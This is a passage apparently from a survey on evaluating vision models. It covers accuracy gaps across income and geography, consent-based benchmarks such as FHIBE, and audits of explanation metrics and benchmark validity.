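Most of the model scores in the preceding sections are averages over all the images in a test set. Anyone who uses such an average to predict how well a model will work for particular people in a particular place assumes that the test images resemble the ones the model will process there, in roughly the same proportions.

Suppose 9,000 test photographs come from rich countries and 1,000 from poor ones. A classifier is right on 90% of the first group and 60% of the second, so its average accuracy is

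(9,000 × 90% + 1,000 × 60%) / 10,000 = 87%.

If the two groups count equally, the average is 75%. Both averages are correct, but someone in a poor country gets 60% accuracy, and the 87% applies only where nine in ten photographs come from rich countries.

### Soap in Nepal

DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019), in *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, measured such a gap with Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from 264 homes in 54 countries. The collection also records each family's monthly income, adjusted for local prices. The researchers tested six systems on 117 kinds of object: commercial services from Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM, and a ResNet-101. An answer counted as correct if human annotators thought that any of the system's top five guesses matched the recorded label.

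All six systems did worse on photographs from poorer homes. Average accuracy was about 10% lower for households living on less than $50 a month than for those living on more than $3,500. It was also about 15 points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States. All six systems labelled soap in a Nepalese home as "food". For soap in a richer British home, their labels included "sink", "faucet" and "soap dispenser".

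DeVries and colleagues suggest that the objects look different and appear in different surroundings; for example, a toothbrush may be in a home without a bathroom. Training data probably contribute too. ImageNet and two other large datasets contain few photographs from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia relative to their populations, and their creators mostly used English words to search for images. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) links the loss of accuracy most closely to texture differences, partly hidden objects and dark lighting.

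Some of the gap may come from the labels. Dollar Street sometimes labels an object by its use, so "refrigerator" can mean pots and pans that keep things cool. A system that answers "pot" has recognised the object but may be marked wrong. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) therefore adds the object's usual name and its function to each label. A straw mat labelled "bed" is now also labelled "straw mat" and "object used for sleeping".

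The country figures are also less certain than the income trend, because 264 homes in 54 countries is only about five homes per country. Even dozens of photographs from one kitchen are weak evidence of what other kitchens in the same country look like.

### Newer models in the same homes

Later researchers have mostly used the procedure from *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (2022), which averages results by household and sorts incomes into three groups. Its formula puts the boundaries at about $90 and $1,800 a month. *DINOv3* (2025) reports these accuracies, in per cent, for three networks that learned from unlabelled images:

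| Model | Low income | Medium income | High income | Africa | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEERv2 | 59.7 | 78.5 | 86.6 | 65.9 | 85.6 |
| DINOv2 | 67.4 | 83.3 | 90.5 | 74.0 | 89.7 |
| DINOv3 | 69.6 | 85.7 | 90.9 | 76.7 | 90.7 |

Whether the newer models are fairer depends on how one measures the gap. The difference in accuracy between high-income and low-income homes shrank from 26.9 points with SEERv2 to 21.3 with DINOv3. But the ratio of errors in low-income homes to errors in high-income ones rose from 3.0 to 3.3. DINOv3 learned without any text, so its results are weak evidence about current chat models.

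*Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko et al., 2023) tested 98 models to see whether gains on ImageNet carry over to other photographs. Each additional percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet was associated with 1.18 points on ImageNetV2, but only 0.53 on Dollar Street, a set of photographs from homes around the world. Accuracy also rose almost twice as fast for European homes as for African ones, and the gap between the two regions more than tripled from the weakest models to the strongest.

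Some widening of the gap is to be expected as models improve, because a model that recognises almost nothing anywhere has almost no gap. Accuracy also rose in African homes, so the tripling is less serious than it sounds. The slower rise in those homes is better evidence than the tripling against using ImageNet scores to measure progress for everyone.

The gap also depends on which homes represent a region, because an accuracy for "Africa" is an average over whichever African homes are in the dataset. For the best CLIP model, Richards and colleagues found a difference of 17.0 points between regions on Dollar Street but only 6.5 on GeoDE, another worldwide collection of household objects. GeoDE has different classes, and its images were crowdsourced, which probably misses many of the poorest homes. *DataComp* (2023) notes that Dollar Street includes homes without Internet access.

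Training can narrow these gaps. In early experiments by Richards and colleagues, retraining only a model's last layer on more representative images cut the regional gap by over two thirds on both datasets. *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* (2022) reports that models trained on a huge, varied set of photographs improved most over a conventional model on photographs from low-income homes (23%) and from Africa (21%). The paper attributes this to the variety of the training images, which is plausible but untested.

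### What dataset papers leave out

Users could judge whether a test set suits their purpose if its creators described who was in it and who labelled it. *Do Datasets Have Politics?* (Scheuerman et al., 2021) analysed 114 papers that introduced vision datasets, from a corpus of about 500 datasets, to find out what dataset creators praise and what they leave out.

The researchers conclude that dataset creators value:

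- efficiency over care for the people involved
- universality over context, as when they present a dataset as covering the visual world rather than certain places
- impartiality over positionality, meaning an account of how the creators' own background shaped their choices
- work on models over work on data.

These four contrasts depend on how the researchers interpreted the texts. A team may also have done work that its paper doesn't mention, such as an ethics review. But if a paper doesn't describe its annotators, readers cannot check whose judgement the labels reflect. Even when a paper describes them, as with the seven European annotators who relabelled ImageNet, readers have to work out which labels their backgrounds might affect.

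### A benchmark built on consent

Scheuerman later joined a Sony AI project that tried to fill many of these gaps. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas.

Three companies recruited the participants, who submitted photographs of themselves and signed consent forms designed to comply with EU data protection law. Participants can withdraw their images at any time and keep the payment. The team painted over bystanders and identifying details such as licence plates, then checked every image by hand.

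Participants reported their own demographics, so no annotator had to guess them from a photograph. The team asked for pronouns rather than gender identity, which can be more sensitive, and for ancestry rather than race, because racial categories differ between countries.

The geographical mix is very different from that of COCO, a widely used dataset of everyday scenes. The COCO figures are estimates.

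| Share of images | FHIBE | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 44.7% | 3.0% |
| Asia and Oceania | 40.6% | 11.4% |
| Europe | 4.4% | 34.2% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 4.2% | 3.1% |
| North America | 6.0% | 48.3% |
| Low-income economies | 0.3% | 0.4% |

FHIBE doesn't mirror the world's population either, so its overall average would be no better at predicting accuracy for a typical user. It is meant for comparing groups. The 0.3% in the last row is a serious gap, because it amounts to only about 30 photographs from the poorest countries, which include Somalia and Burkina Faso. The entry requirements may contribute, since participants had to pass a short English test and submit photographs from a digital device with at least eight megapixels.

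Xiang and colleagues tested models on eight tasks, such as detecting faces and estimating poses. The models tended to do best on people aged 18 to 29, people with lighter skin and people of Asian ancestry. They tended to do worst on people over 50, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry. Individual models could differ sharply from this pattern. One face detector, MTCNN, did best on a group of light-skinned people of African ancestry who use "she", and worst on a group of people of European ancestry who use "he".

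The detailed labels also helped explain some of the gaps. Face verification models, which decide whether two photographs show the same person, were less accurate for people who use "she". The researchers traced this to greater variation in hairstyle, which suggests making the models less sensitive to hair rather than collecting more women's faces.

Subgroup scores need as much care as overall scores. In person detection, for example, models were more accurate for people with darker skin on FHIBE but for people with lighter skin on another dataset, FACET. When the researchers kept only FHIBE images in which most of the body was visible, they found no statistically significant difference between skin tones. The smaller sample makes a difference harder to detect, but the original gap may have come largely from how much of each person was visible.

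They also tested two older vision-language models. CLIP chose a gender-neutral description for 69% of people who use "he" but only 38% of those who use "she". When asked what crime the person in a photograph had committed, BLIP-2 gave toxic answers more often for people of African or Asian ancestry. These results show that FHIBE can detect such biases, but they don't establish whether current models have them.

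### Do benchmarks embed power?

Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, argue that unrepresentative benchmarks are part of a wider injustice. They draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who described five forms of oppression, and find four of them in AI benchmarking:

- Exploitation: many researchers work to raise scores, while well-funded companies are best placed to profit from the results.
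- Marginalisation: researchers who cannot afford to compete, or who study something the main benchmarks ignore, get little recognition.
- Powerlessness: users and most researchers have to accept standards they had no part in setting.
- Cultural imperialism: one group's idea of a right answer passes for a neutral standard.

They attribute the harm to many individually defensible decisions and do not accuse every researcher of bad faith. For example, data are expensive, and collecting more from a region that a benchmark barely covers will hardly raise a model's score. Developers therefore have little reason to collect them, and the benchmark hides the resulting weakness.

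Most of their evidence concerns language models, including a study of 20 question-answering datasets and the review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues. Some of their claims are also well supported in vision. An estimated 89.1% of COCO's images come from high-income economies, and Dollar Street shows that accuracy can be high on average but much lower for poor homes. Scheuerman and colleagues found a preference for impartiality over positionality, which supports the concern that a particular group's judgement can be mistaken for a neutral standard.

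The claim about incentives is less certain. Incentives could explain why accuracy rose faster for European homes, but so could the fact that most photographs on the web come from richer places, which is a simpler explanation and holds whatever developers optimise for. Testing the claim would require comparing similar developers who worked towards different benchmarks.

The accuracy results do not show whether benchmarking exploits or marginalises researchers. *On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Datasets* examines the main texts on ImageNet, a vision dataset, and argues that large datasets make some of the labour behind them invisible. This supports a concern about recognition for that labour, but an analysis of texts cannot measure who gained or lost from the benchmark. Whether such losses amount to oppression is also a moral question, which accuracy figures cannot settle.

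### Comparing methods without representing a population

One reply is that a benchmark can be useful for comparing methods even if it doesn't represent any particular group of people, since models tend to rank in a similar order on ImageNet and on other datasets.

The results from Richards and colleagues partly support this. Across their 98 models, ImageNet accuracy accounted for 93% of the variation in Dollar Street accuracy in a straight-line fit, so a model that is much better on one is usually better on the other. That correlation is good enough for many research decisions, but a model's ImageNet score is not an estimate of its accuracy in a poor home.

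The mix of photographs can even change which of two classifiers has the higher average accuracy. Suppose a second classifier scores 86% on photographs from the rich countries in the opening example and 80% on those from the poor ones. Its average is 85.4%, below the first classifier's 87%. If the two groups of countries are weighted equally, the second classifier's average is higher, at 83% compared with 75%.

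Models with similar ImageNet accuracy can also differ in their accuracy on Dollar Street. *STAMP* (Mahbub and Biswas, 2026) scored 27 models by how much more alike their outputs were for two ImageNet photographs of the same class than for two of different classes. This score had a rank correlation of 0.804 with accuracy on Dollar Street, even after the researchers controlled for ImageNet accuracy.

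### The cost of labelling people

Reporting results by subgroup would avoid much of this problem, but it requires subgroup labels. Guessing people's race or gender from photographs can misclassify them and reinforce stereotypes, while asking them creates a record of sensitive information. Dollar Street largely avoids classifying people by recording where a home is and how much the family earns. But Xiang and colleagues point out that the dataset's creators did not list AI development as a purpose when they obtained consent.

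FHIBE reduces these problems, but it was expensive to make. The team collected 28,703 photographs for nearly $308,500 and kept 10,318, or about $30 per usable image, excluding about $450,000 in fixed costs. Higher payments for people who were hard to recruit may also have encouraged fraud. The team removed 3,848 suspicious images, then checked 400 of the remaining participants and found photographs of 14 of them online. It removed those 14 too, but could not check everyone as thoroughly.

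The benchmark's team collected information on disability and pregnancy but, to protect privacy, published only totals, so outside researchers cannot use those labels to check whether a model fails disabled or pregnant people.

More detailed labels also create a statistical problem. Dividing FHIBE by age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone produces 1,234 groups with a median of nine images each. In a group of nine, one more mistake lowers accuracy by 11 points, so some of the largest gaps between such groups will be due to chance. For this reason, Xiang and colleagues required at least ten people per group and a statistical test when they looked for the groups on which models performed best and worst.

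## Audits of explanation metrics and benchmarks

Explanation metrics can be as unstable as scores for small subgroups, and researchers have no correct attribution maps to check them against. They can still test whether a metric ranks attribution methods in the same order on different images, ranks meaningless maps last, and agrees with other metrics meant to measure the same property.

### Images as examiners

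Psychologists face a similar problem when several examiners assess the same people with several questionnaires. In 2020, Tomsett and colleagues adapted their solution by treating each image as an examiner that ranks the attribution methods. They proposed three checks:

- Different images should rank the methods in a similar order.
- An image that gets a bad score with one method should get a bad score with the others.
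- Two metrics of the same construct should give similar results.

Tomsett and colleagues tried these checks on two faithfulness metrics and judged both unreliable, according to *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024).

Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, applied the same thinking to scores for 2×2 grids of photographs. Two photographs in each grid show the target class, and a map's precision is the share of its positive values that falls on those two. To measure how far the images agree on a ranking, the researchers used Krippendorff's alpha,

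α = 1 − D_observed / D_chance,

where D_observed is the disagreement between the images' rankings and D_chance is the disagreement expected from random rankings. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none beyond chance.

With a ResNet-50, the rankings by precision had an alpha of 0.88 on grids of cats and sports cars and 0.71 on grids drawn from all of ImageNet. With VGG-11, alpha stayed below 0.6. By a common rule of thumb, alpha should be at least 0.8, so precision met the threshold only in the easiest case, the ResNet-50 on cats and sports cars. Fresz and colleagues nevertheless call their metrics reliable in most cases.

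They also tested whether the same grids were hard for every method. The correlations were mostly below 0.8. Some came close to 1 on grids of two very similar breeds of mountain dog, but all the methods did badly on those grids, so the methods agreed most where they all failed. Low agreement isn't clearly a fault in the metric. If one method struggles with small objects and another with fine textures, a sound metric should give them worse scores on different images.

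A metric can also be reliable for the wrong reason. B-cos, one of the tested methods, consistently scored badly on specificity because that metric rewards negative values on the photographs of other classes, and B-cos gives almost no pixels a negative value. The consistency mostly reflects how B-cos assigns values. Fresz and colleagues also point out that an explanation marking a single pixel could get a perfect score while giving the user almost no information.

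### Maps that ought to lose

*An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, 2023) applied 14 metrics to nine attribution methods and to three dummy maps used as controls: random values, the output of an edge detector, and a bright blob in the centre of the picture. The test used 2,000 ImageNet photographs with two networks and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with one.

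The right score for a dummy map depends on the property being measured. The blob never changes, so it should score highest on robustness and fail a test that randomises the network's weights. For faithfulness, the researchers expected all three dummy maps to score badly, because none of them uses the model.

No faithfulness metric ranked random maps, the blob and the edge detector all low on every network and dataset. Pixel flipping and its region-based variant, Selectivity, ranked random maps highly on ResNet-50. The Monotonicity metric ranked the blob first on one dataset and last on another. One robustness metric rated the edge detector among the best methods, although slight noise in a photograph creates new edges.

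The most damaging result is that random maps rank well, which fits the evidence that scattered replacement pixels can ruin a network's output wherever they fall. The case against metrics that give the other two dummies good scores is weaker. Subjects are often centred, so a central blob may cover more of the pixels a classifier used than a noisy gradient map does, and ranking the blob higher could be correct.

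Dummy maps can expose gross failures, but they cannot show whether a metric separates a faithful map from a convincing false one. In the husky example, a metric that rewarded plausible maps would score them above a random map, yet it would still score the false map of the dog above the faithful map of the snow.

### Agreement between metrics

Stassin and colleagues also compared the metrics with one another using Kendall's τ, which is the share of method pairs that two metrics rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

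| Metrics compared | Construct | ResNet-50, ImageNet | VGG-16, ImageNet | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparseness and Complexity | Complexity | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Maximum and average sensitivity | Robustness | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Randomising the weights and changing the class | Randomisation | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.53 |

Among the six faithfulness metrics, no pair had a significant correlation in all three settings. One pair's correlation went from −0.67 to −0.01 when the researchers changed only the replacement value. However, with 12 maps and 15 pairs of metrics to compare, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.6 to count as significant, so moderate agreement remains possible.

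*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) made a much larger comparison, running 17 explanation methods and 20 metrics on photographs, 3D scans and point clouds, for 7,560 combinations. For each method, Klein, Lüth and colleagues tested whether its ranks under different metrics varied less than random ranks would. On images, they did in 44% of cases for faithfulness metrics, 40% for robustness metrics and 100% for complexity metrics. One method, which combines a transformer's attention with relevance propagation, ranked first under three faithfulness metrics and 16th or 17th under three others.

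The three complexity metrics agree perfectly because they share the assumption that the location of important pixels does not matter. They give 100 important pixels in one compact patch the same score as 100 scattered across the picture. Layer-wise relevance propagation ranked as the simplest method and Grad-CAM ranked 12th, although Klein and colleagues found Grad-CAM's maps more localised and less noisy. Adding more metrics that share this assumption would make the agreement look stronger without testing it.

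Klein and colleagues recommend ranking the methods under each metric, then reporting the average rank and how much the ranks vary, to reduce the influence of any single metric. Expected Gradients, a variant of Integrated Gradients that uses many reference images, did well by this standard. On images, its average rank was 5.9 for faithfulness and 4.2 for robustness, but it came last for complexity.

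Using 11 faithfulness metrics is better than trusting one, but nearly all of them alter the input and measure the change in output, so their results are far from independent. The comparison also includes no dummy maps, so it doesn't show whether the leading method is good or only better than the others. In the study by Clark and colleagues, Expected Gradients (also known as Gradient SHAP) was one of the methods whose maps barely showed whether a classifier relied on the watermark.

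### Slight and severe disturbances

MetaQuantus, the procedure that Hedström, Bommer and colleagues introduced in their 2023 paper on meta-evaluation, tests one metric at a time:

1. Use the metric to score maps from several attribution methods.
2. Disturb the photographs or the network's weights slightly, compute new maps and score them. The scores and the order of the methods should stay about the same.
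3. Repeat this with a severe disturbance. The results should now change clearly.
4. Express each check as a number between 0 and 1, and average the numbers.

A metric that gave every map the same score would average about 0.5, because it would pass the checks for stability and fail the checks for change. The best reliability scores for the weight-randomisation tests, 0.55 to 0.74, are therefore modest.

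Miró-Nicolau and colleagues report that pixel flipping did best of ten faithfulness metrics tested with MetaQuantus. But pixel flipping is also one of the metrics that gave random maps a good rank, and Tomsett and colleagues had rejected a closely related metric. These results can all be true because a metric may respond to disturbances in an orderly way and still fail to tell a real map from noise, so passing one audit is weak evidence that it will pass another.

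MetaQuantus cannot show that a metric measures faithfulness. For example, a metric could reward explanation maps for marking the dog in a photo of a dog in snow. Slight noise would leave the maps on the dog and the scores unchanged, while severe noise would scatter the maps and lower the scores. The metric would pass both checks even if the classifier had used only the snow.

### Pairs with a presumed winner

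Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, propose a more direct test. If explanation u is more faithful than explanation v, a good metric F should prefer u. They define the metric's diagnosticity as the probability that it does:

D(F) = P(F prefers u, given that u is more faithful than v).

Pairs whose order is known are hard to find. For u, the researchers used the output of a method that examines the model, such as LIME or Integrated Gradients, and for v they gave every word a random score. They made 8,000 pairs for each combination of three text datasets and two classifiers, one based on the language model BERT and the other a small convolutional network (CNN). The table gives the average diagnosticity in per cent.

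| Metric | What it checks | BERT | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | How far the class probability falls without the top-ranked words | 76.7 | 75.5 |
| Sufficiency | How far it falls with only the top-ranked words | 73.6 | 75.1 |
| Monotonicity | Whether the probability rises as more important words return | 73.3 | 74.9 |
| Correlation | Whether a word's importance matches the effect of removing it | 66.9 | 71.0 |
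| Fraction of words | How many words must go before the answer changes | 67.6 | 64.0 |
| Most important word | Whether removing one word changes the answer | 8.1 | 10.5 |

A metric that chose at random would score 50%. The metric in the last row scores far lower because it answers only yes or no, so most pairs tie, and a tie counts as a failure.

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the text counterparts of deletion and insertion. These metrics also require less computation, with at most five model runs per explanation, while the two correlation-based metrics require one run per word, or about 87 on average.

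The researchers only presume that the pairs are in the right order, but they prove that if a share ε of them is reversed, the estimate is off by at most ε. For example, a perfect metric would score 80% if one pair in five were reversed.

For text, ε is plausibly small, but for photographs its size is part of what researchers disagree about. Under ROAR, which retrains the network, Integrated Gradients did no better than a random ranking. If an auditor assumes that Integrated Gradients beats random scores, ROAR will look like a bad metric. If ROAR is right, the assumption behind the pairs is wrong. Diagnosticity cannot settle the disagreement, because calculating it requires that same assumption.

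Miró-Nicolau and colleagues avoid assuming in advance which explanations are best by using decision trees, which classify an image through a series of tests on single pixels. They trained the trees on artificial images of circles, squares and crosses, and took the explanations directly from these tests. The Faithfulness Correlation metric, where 1 is perfect, gave the explanations an average of 0.79 on black backgrounds but 0.30 on textured ones. Since the explanations came directly from the trees in both experiments, the drop is good evidence that the metric responds to something besides faithfulness.

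The researchers also count every result short of perfect as an error in the metric, which is too strict. A decision tree shows exactly which pixels it used, but not how important each one was. The researchers measured importance by how well each of the tree's questions sorted the training data, which may not match a pixel's effect on a particular output. Another of their four metrics, Region Perturbation, averages how far the model's output falls as regions of the image are removed. Its highest possible value depends on the model and the image, so even a perfect explanation may score below 1.

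### Choosing the settings that win

Most faithfulness metrics leave several decisions to the user. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, show how someone could exploit this. They took three common batch sizes for removing pixels, three common replacements for those pixels and the option of rescaling the explanation map first. They then searched the 18 combinations for the one that most favoured a chosen method over other methods.

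On small chest X-rays, any of three methods could score best. The scores are areas under the deletion curve, so lower is better, and they can be compared only within a row.

| Settings | Layer-wise relevance propagation | Plain gradients | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| Chosen to favour relevance propagation | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Chosen to favour plain gradients | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
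| Chosen to favour Kernel SHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

A reviewer would probably accept any setting in the search. A researcher could also reach the same result honestly, by trying a few settings and keeping the one that seems to work.

Manipulating a metric's settings does not always change which explanation method ranks first. On 100 ImageNet photographs, plain gradients ranked first under the default settings and all three manipulated ones. Localisation metrics such as the pointing game are also harder to manipulate because they have few or no settings.

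Wickstrøm and colleagues propose a defence called Mean Resilience Rank. It ranks the methods under every combination of settings, starting from 0 for the best. Each rank is then divided by the number of methods, and the results are averaged. Across four datasets, relevance propagation scored 0.29, Kernel SHAP 0.31 and plain gradients 0.41. The ranks varied too much between settings for the gap between the top two to be meaningful. On ImageNet, plain gradients had the worst average rank despite ranking first in all four settings just described, so results from a handful of settings can be misleading.

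Averaging over settings makes it harder to pick one that happens to give a favourable result, but evaluators still have to choose which settings to include. As with averaging over replacement values, including several similar settings gives their shared bias more weight. The ranks also depend on which methods are compared, and each added setting requires more computation.

### What benchmark papers report

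Benchmarks have recorded answers, so auditors ask different questions about them. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks, examining how the papers described their own evidence. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. 35.2% compared their benchmark with others for similar abilities, and 27.0% used at least some questions chosen because the data were easy to obtain. Most papers (78.2%) defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

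The review's own findings have limited reliability. Two reviewers assessed each of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A difference of a few points between two of the review's percentages therefore deserves little weight, though a figure as low as 16% is still a clear warning. The review also describes what papers report more than whether their benchmarks are valid, since a paper can report plenty of evidence for a bad benchmark.

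### The concept or the format?

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) used models' scores to test the validity of benchmarks. They ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for the main analysis. They looked for convergent evidence, such as similar model rankings on two reasoning benchmarks, and discriminant evidence, such as less similar rankings on a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark.

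Reasoning benchmarks agreed with one another, but they often agreed just as well with knowledge benchmarks. The researchers checked this on individual questions by fitting a statistical model that gives each language model a hidden level of ability. They tested whether two separate abilities predicted the answers to a pair of benchmarks better than one shared ability did. Using separate abilities improved the predictions no more for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark than for two reasoning benchmarks. Many safety benchmarks with the same stated aim, such as measuring bias, agreed only weakly with one another.

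In one analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, sharing a scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as measuring the same concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

Some benchmarks seemed to measure a concept other than the intended one. BBQ tests for bias with questions about short passages describing two people, and sometimes the right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information. A model may get these questions wrong because it is biased or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks.

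The claim that format matters is well supported, but how strongly the results support the claim that it matters more than a shared concept depends on how the researchers categorized the formats. The coefficients above come from sorting the formats into three kinds: multiple choice, free answers matched to a key, and free answers graded by another language model. When the researchers analyzed the same scores using only two kinds, graded by a model or not, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the effect of a shared concept disappeared.

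Desai and colleagues also interpret weak agreement cautiously. Two bias benchmarks may disagree because one is bad or because "bias" covers several different things. Strong agreement is ambiguous as well, since a generally capable model does well on most tests.

These figures describe language benchmarks, but the same reasoning applies to vision. As with ImageNet and Dollar Street, a new vision benchmark can easily agree with an old one just because better models do better on both. Its makers would also need to show that it agrees less with benchmarks for other abilities. A shared format is a particular danger for vision-language models. Two multiple-choice benchmarks, one about counting and the other about X-rays, might rank models alike because both reward guessing from the options. A fair test would cover several visual skills in several formats and check whether scores depend more on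 the skill than on the format.

### A drone benchmark in five layers

Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, audit one vision benchmark, AeroIntent, in more depth. It contains simulated videos of drones, and a model must classify each drone as in transit, on reconnaissance, probing, striking or escaping. The benchmark's reported score is 71.56%. Su and Zhang ask whether scores like this show that a model has learned how the drone moves, especially its radial velocity (the speed at which it approaches or recedes).

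| Layer | Question | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Are the measurements right, and is the motion visible? | Two measurements of radial velocity disagree about its direction on 7 of 20 flights |
| Representation | Can a simple readout recover the velocity from image features? | The best positive correlation on new flights is 0.08 |
| Decoding | How strong a signal would the readout have detected? | A correlation of about 0.6 |
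| Use | Could the accuracy come from something else? | One classifier falls from 94.3% to 40.8% on new flight paths |
| Behaviour | Do the answers change when only the motion changes? | The released videos do not allow this test |

The decoding layer prevents the mistake of treating a correlation of 0.08 as proof that the image features contain no information about velocity. The dataset has only 22 flight paths, each shown with eight combinations of aircraft and payload, so the test could reliably detect only a strong signal.

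Su and Zhang checked this limit by planting artificial signals. When they added a signal with a correlation of 0.60 directly to the readout's inputs, the test found it 99 times out of 100. When they hid signals among the 512 original features, the test missed all of them, even at a correlation of 0.80, because the readout kept only the two main patterns of variation in the features, which did not include the planted signal. Their audit therefore rules out only strong signals of a kind that this readout can detect.

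The clearest warning about the score comes from the use layer. The classifier that fell to 40.8% used only the position and size of the box around the drone. It did well when the same flight path had appeared in training with a different aircraft, which suggests that it had memorised paths. Part of the drop may also be due to a lack of examples, because only two flight paths show an escape, and holding one out for testing leaves the classifier only one to learn from.

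Another classifier averaged image features over the 16 frames of each clip and reached 65.5% on new flight paths. Shuffling the frames did not change any of its predictions, so it cannot have used their order. This is strong evidence that a model can do fairly well on AeroIntent from static cues.

The audit is weaker evidence that AeroIntent fails to measure intent. The auditors chose radial velocity as what a model should understand, but a model might recognise a reconnaissance flight from where the drone is in the scene. They also trained their own classifiers, so they did not show how the model that produced the 71.56% result works.

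Some of the audit's conclusions depend on its analysis choices. Su and Zhang argue that the motion is barely visible because the drone's apparent size changes by an average of only 0.26% per clip. But increases and decreases in size cancel out in that average, and the largest change was 2.9%. In a comparison of the two velocity measurements, excluding 3 extreme videos out of 157 reversed the sign of the difference, though the difference was not statistically significant either way.

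Su and Zhang report the comparison both ways and state in an appendix what would overturn each conclusion. A more flexible readout that consistently recovered the velocity would overturn their negative result about the image features. More flight paths would let the test detect weaker signals.
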